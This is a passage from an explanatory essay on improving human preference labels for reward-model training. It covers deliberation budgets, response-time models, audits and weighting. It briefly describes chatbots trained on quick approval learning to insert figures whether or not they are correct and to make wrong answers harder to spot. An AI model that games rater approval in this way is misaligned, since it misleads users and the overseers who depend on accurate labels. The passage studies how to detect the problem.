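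Even a program that passed these tests could become unreliable once a developer trained a chatbot on its predictions. Evans warns that training on signals that are quick to collect may work at first, because they correlate with slow judgements, but that the two may later diverge. Predictions of considered judgements are also quick to collect, so they carry the same risk. If the program has learned that raters come to prefer reviews with figures in them, the chatbot may learn to add figures whether or not they are correct. To notice this, the developer would have to keep collecting real considered judgements on the chatbot's newest answers.

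## Choosing which judgements to reconsider

Even with a good prediction program, a developer has to pay for some real considered judgements and choose which pairs of responses to spend them on. It makes sense to have a rater deliberate on pair i when

p_i × v_i > c_i

Here p_i is the chance that deliberation will reverse the quick judgement, v_i is the value of correcting the label if it does, and c_i is the cost of deliberation.

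Suppose raters cost $30 an hour and the developer is considering three pairs. Checking the two reviews of the business plan takes twenty minutes, and rereading two poems about a goldfish takes ten. The third pair gives different names for the president of South Africa, which takes one minute to look up. The chances and values in the table are invented.

| Pair | Chance of reversal | Value of correcting it | Expected gain | Cost | Gain per dollar |
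|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business-plan reviews | 20% | $100 | $20 | $10 | 2.0 |
| Poems | 40% | $5 | $2 | $5 | 0.4 |
| Name of the president | 1% | $300 | $3 | $0.50 | 6.0 |

The developer should pay for reconsidering the judgements about the reviews and the president's name but not those about the poems, although the poem judgements are the most likely to be reversed. If the budget is too small for every judgement that passes the test, the developer should start with those that have the highest gain per dollar.

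The chance p_i should exclude reversals that would also happen in an ordinary retest, because replacing one random answer with another gains nothing. If raters reverse their choice between the poems 38% of the time in an ordinary retest, deliberation adds only 2 percentage points, and the expected gain falls to ten cents.

The value v_i includes what a reward model learns from the label about similar prompts, and it rises with the stakes. A question about a drug dose is therefore worth checking at a lower chance of reversal than a question about a film. But high stakes are not evidence that the rater was wrong, so the developer needs other signals to estimate p_i.

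### Stated confidence and disagreement

The simplest signal is the rater's own confidence. In the small retest study described earlier, people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones. Nobody in that study deliberated before answering again, so the result may only show that weak preferences are noisier.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested stated confidence and two other signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between AI responses. Four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight, and the dataset records how long they took. The researchers ranked comparisons by how strong the preference seemed, then trained a reward model to give stronger preferences a larger gap in score. If a signal reflects strength, the reward model should do better on new comparisons.

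Agreement between the four raters worked best, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = .41), and response time did not help.

The comparison somewhat favours agreement, because ordinary training used one person's label for each pair, while the agreement score also used the other three people's votes. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more judgements, which cost more to collect.

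Raters who want different things from a review may also still disagree after checking the figures, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean they are likely to change their judgements.

Working conditions also affect disagreement. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, agreement between three annotators was 0.98 (out of a maximum of 1) on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on tweets where the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Tweet length made almost no difference. Most of the long gaps were in later batches, when the annotators, who were students, had tests and deadlines. A developer who sent every disputed tweet back for reconsideration would partly be selecting tweets that were labelled when the annotators were busy.

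### How response time could reveal a close call

A rater who hesitates may be unsure, and recording the hesitation costs almost nothing. Psychologists often explain the connection with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until one is far enough ahead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a version in which the evidence after time τ is

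E(τ) = uτ + W(τ)

Here u is the strength of the preference for A over B, and W(τ) is accumulated random noise. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches a threshold a, and B if it reaches −a. It follows that

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au)

Tanh levels off at 1 as its input grows. When u is zero, the average decision time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2au. The table shows both results for a = 1.

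| Strength of preference u | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices alone hardly distinguish the last two rows, since both people would choose A about 49 or 50 times out of 50. But the person with the stronger preference decides in about half the time. Li and colleagues therefore count each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, and divide the average choice by the average decision time, which gives u/a. In simulations based on three datasets of real choices and response times, this method identified a person's favourite option more reliably than choices alone did.

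The improvement came mainly from strong preferences. For weak ones, response times added little information beyond repeated choices. A developer looking for doubtful labels cares more about weak preferences, but usually has only one label for each pair, so a slow answer may be the only sign that the rater found the options close.

Comparing one rater's speed with another's is risky because their thresholds, a, may differ. Suppose u = 1 for two raters. The one with a threshold of 2 takes 1.93 units of time on average and chooses A 98% of the time. The other, who is less cautious and has a threshold of 1, takes 0.76 units and chooses A 88% of the time. The slower rater is more consistent, though their preference is no stronger. A developer should therefore compare the time a rater takes on each answer with that rater's usual time.

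Reading time is a further complication because it varies with the length of the text. The model describes only the time spent deciding, and Li and colleagues assume a constant time for everything else, such as taking in the question. If a rater reads for 300 seconds and decides in 10, a text that is 10% longer adds 30 seconds of reading, three times the decision time.

Other researchers have used the same kind of model to argue for collecting response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports a proof that a reward model can't always adapt to new kinds of raters from their choices alone, and that response times remove this obstacle. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of a group of anonymous raters who want different things. It notes that standard preference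 datasets do not yet record them, although MultiPref is an exception. These results depend on people making decisions roughly as the model describes.

### Mixed evidence on slow answers

Data from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, provide some support for the model. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) analysed 22,451 judgements by 1,727 people in the United States, leaving out answers that took more than two minutes. They used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued features such as youth, then calculated how likely the person was to make the car swerve. People took longer to answer when this probability was close to 50%.

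The study links slow answers to close calls, but it did not test whether people would later change those answers. Boerstler and colleagues asked the same questions repeatedly and found only a weak link between answering slowly and changing the answer.

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) measured how consistent people's choices were. He had 138 people choose from 50 menus of gift cards, and they could pick more than one option from a menu. He then calculated how many of each person's choices he would have to discard for the rest to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The average was about 11 of the 50, and the number tended to be higher for slower participants (a rank correlation of 0.41).

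This compares different people, so it doesn't show which of one person's answers are doubtful. Gerasimou suggests that people with higher cognitive ability may be faster and more consistent. Slow people may also be prone to second thoughts, or they may lack a clear preference and fail to find one however long they take. If the last explanation is right, more time wouldn't help them.

Other studies found no useful link. In the study of tweets, the time between an annotator's successive labels was nearly the same whether all three annotators agreed, two agreed or none did. Annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but the largest increase in speed came well before the sharpest fall in agreement. Kaufmann and colleagues compared response times only within the same rater and between texts of similar length, and still found them unhelpful. They suggest this may be because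 the times recorded in MultiPref include time spent on extra ratings and written justifications.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They spent an average of 54 seconds when the suggestion was wrong and 55 when it was right. Their average time was the same whether their final answer was right or wrong.

One possible reason for these results is that very quick and very slow answers can both be poor, a pattern that a simple correlation between time and quality could miss. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) reports that evaluations took about 150 seconds on average. Large disagreements between two annotators often involved either very brief evaluations, in which an annotator gave several responses the same score, or evaluations lasting more than 1,000 seconds.

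The time a rater takes can also reflect both hesitation and careful checking. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare pairs of responses in which the text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it. Across 1,000 pairs, raters agreed less when reading times were longer, but more when they reread a response. Of the people who reread anything, 74% returned last to the response they went on to choose, perhaps to confirm their choice.

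The clearest positive results for response time come from short choices between a few options or features, where deciding takes up much of the time. For long chatbot answers, it is probably a weak signal unless the developer can separate reading time from deciding time. Even then, it may mainly identify pairs with a high retest baseline.

### Unchecked claims, surface cues and forecasts

Records of reading can also show what a rater never looked at. De Langis and colleagues found that people were especially likely to skip the later parts of responses. If a rater skipped the last paragraph of review B, which contains the warning about the seventh month, the developer has a reason to ask again, even if the rater was confident. The developer has a similar reason if the rater never opened the cash table or a source.

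The number of unchecked claims is a crude measure, because some mistakes are harder to notice than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, people corrected 82% of errors such as two confused digits, but accuracy was only 31% when finding the error required a conceptual understanding of the labelling rules. A developer should therefore give more weight to claims that raters can't assess at a glance. The shoppers studied by Liang and colleagues lowered their ratings after learning a missing fact, which makes it plausible that unchecked claims predict which judgements will change, but the study did not test this.

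Software can check for surface cues by testing whether the rater chose the longer, more polished or more flattering response. Flagging every such choice would waste effort, because most people favour longer answers and those answers are often better. A narrower rule would flag the choice of a longer response only when it is much longer and a model trained to disregard length rates the shorter one higher.

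A model could also combine all these signals to predict which judgements raters would reverse. It would need examples of quick and considered judgements to learn from, and the forecasts of belief change described earlier were only slightly better than predicting no change. The gap between a reward model's scores is easier to obtain, and a small gap suggests a close call. But a reward model trained on quick labels may score a flattering review much higher than the alternative. An AI model that reads the cash table and reports a conflict with the rater's choice gives a more independent reason to reconsider, provided it doesn't make the same mistake as the rater.

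### Confident errors

Low confidence, hesitation and disagreement are all signs of uncertainty, so choosing judgements by these signs misses errors that raters make confidently. In the drift-diffusion model, this happens because the strength u describes the preference at first reading, including any effect of flattery or polish.

In the business-plan example, considered judgements favour B by one point, and the first impression adds two points for A. Suppose a more skilful flatterer adds five points instead. The quick gap is then four points in A's favour, so u = 2 when a = 1. About 98% of raters choose A, in roughly half the time they would need for an evenly matched pair. After checking the figures, 73% of them would choose B, so the developer receives fast, confident and nearly unanimous labels that most raters got wrong by their own standards.

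Training on approval may make such pairs more common, since it made wrong answers harder to spot in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs and flags 200 of them for signs of uncertainty. Deliberation would reverse 30% of the flagged labels and 10% of the others.

| Group | Pairs | Reversal rate | Labels that would reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as uncertain | 200 | 30% | 60 |
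| Not flagged | 800 | 10% | 80 |

If the developer reconsidered only the flagged pairs, they would find 60 of the 140 reversals and have no indication that the other 80 exist. They might conclude that the signals work well, because flagged pairs often reverse.

To find out what the signals miss, the developer has to audit a random sample of the unflagged pairs. Deliberating on 100 of them would produce about ten reversals, and the 95% confidence interval for the reversal rate would run from roughly 4% to 16%. If 60 random pairs produced no reversals, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Raters should not know in advance which pairs the developer will audit, or they may judge those pairs more carefully the first time.

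### Correcting many quick labels with a few slow ones

A random sample can also correct the average of all the quick labels. The developer collects quick labels from most raters, and both a quick and a slow label from a few raters chosen at random. The estimate is

average quick label + average of (slow label − quick label)

Suppose 60% of 475 quick labels on the business plan favour A over B. Another 25 raters judge quickly, then again after twenty minutes with the cash table. Three switch from A to B, and nobody switches the other way, so A's share among these raters falls by 3/25, or 12 percentage points. Applying that correction to the 60% gives an estimated considered share of 48% for A.

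If a quick label takes one minute, this costs 475 + 25 × 21 = 1,000 minutes, the same as 50 slow labels or 1,000 quick ones. The variance of the estimate is about

0.25/475 + (r − m²)/25

where r is the share of raters who reverse and m is the net movement from one response to the other. The first term is only 0.0005, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 25 pairs of labels. When 5% of raters reverse, the variance is about 0.0025. When 20% reverse, it is about 0.008, which is worse than the 0.005 from 50 slow labels alone.

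With this split of the budget, the mixture has a lower variance than slow labels alone only if fewer than about 11% to 13% of raters reverse their quick judgements, depending on how one-sided the reversals are. If reversals are more common, the quick labels predict the slow ones too poorly to justify spending half the budget on them.

A third option is to use only quick labels. The table compares the expected squared error of all three options, assuming the slow labels are unbiased.

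| Raters who reverse | Direction | 1,000 quick labels | 475 quick labels and 25 pairs | 50 slow labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Equal both ways | 0.0003 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 5% | All one way | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 0.0050 |
| 10% | All one way | 0.0103 | 0.0041 | 0.0050 |
| 20% | Equal both ways | 0.0003 | 0.0085 | 0.0050 |
| 20% | All one way | 0.0403 | 0.0069 | 0.0050 |

With so few minutes, the mixture is clearly the best choice only in the middle row, where reversals are fairly uncommon but all go the same way. With ten times as many minutes, the mixture's variance at a 5% reversal rate falls to about 0.00025, and it beats quick labels alone once first impressions shift the result by more than about 1.5 points. A developer won't know beforehand how often judgements reverse or in which direction, so it is sensible to start with a small random pilot.

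### Weighting the pairs that a predictor chose

The correction above works because the developer chooses the sample at random. If the developer instead uses a predictor to choose which pairs to reconsider, raters will reverse their judgements on those pairs more often than on the rest, and the average for those pairs will overstate how often raters' first judgements differ from their considered ones.

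Suppose that every reversal among the 1,000 pairs goes from the more flattering response to the more critical one. The developer reconsiders a random half of the 200 flagged pairs and a random tenth of the 800 others. The expected result is 30 reversals among 100 flagged pairs and 8 among 80 unflagged ones, or 38 out of 180. That is 21%, although the true rate across all 1,000 pairs is 14%.

To correct this, the developer divides each reversal by the chance that its pair had of being selected:

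estimated reversals = 30/0.5 + 8/0.1 = 60 + 80 = 140

Each unflagged pair in the sample stands for ten pairs, and each flagged one stands for two. Weighting the pairs this way gives 140 out of 1,000, which is correct. The same weights apply when the developer averages the differences between slow and quick labels, or trains a reward model on the reconsidered pairs. Without these weights, the reward model would learn mostly from pairs that looked doubtful.

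Weighting cannot correct for pairs that had no chance of selection, and very small chances make the estimate unstable. If the developer reconsidered only 1% of the unflagged pairs, one reversal among those eight would count as 100 reversals and add 10 percentage points to the estimate. The developer should therefore set a reasonable minimum chance of selection for every pair, even when the predictor rates a reversal as very unlikely.

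### Scoring a predictor

The decision rule multiplies the chance of reversal by the value of a correction, so the forecasts need to be accurate as probabilities. A predictor is *calibrated* if about 30% of the pairs it gives a 30% chance of reversal do reverse, and likewise for its other forecasts. Suppose it gives the business-plan reviews a 20% chance when the true figure is 5%. The estimated gain from checking is then $20, but the true expected gain is $5, which is less than the $10 it costs.

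The developer can test calibration by grouping pairs with similar forecasts and comparing each group's average forecast with the share that reverses. The test has to include randomly chosen pairs with low forecasts, because confident errors would appear there. It also needs a fair number of pairs in each group. With 100 pairs in a group and a true reversal rate of 30%, the observed share would typically be off by about 5 percentage points.

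Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful. One that gives every pair in the example a 14% chance of reversal is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the developer choose which pairs to reconsider. A second measure is the number of reversals found per hour of deliberation. At twenty minutes per pair, a rater can reconsider three pairs an hour. Raters would find 0.9 reversals an hour among the flagged pairs, roughly double the 0.42 they would find among pairs chosen at random.

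This score can be misleading if the predictor mostly finds pairs on which raters answer at random. Suppose raters reverse 45% of their choices between poems after deliberating and 43% in an ordinary retest, and that the figures for business-plan reviews are 23% and 15%. In the table, each pair takes twenty minutes for both kinds of writing.

| Pairs chosen | All reversals per hour | Reversals beyond the retest baseline per hour |
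|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.35 | 0.06 |
| Business-plan reviews | 0.69 | 0.24 |

A predictor that chose poems would find almost twice as many reversals, but only a quarter as many caused by deliberation. The developer should therefore score predictors on reversals beyond the retest baseline, which requires a retest group for the same kinds of pairs. Multiplying the number of these extra reversals per hour by the value of a correction gives the expected gain per hour, which the developer can compare with the rater's pay.
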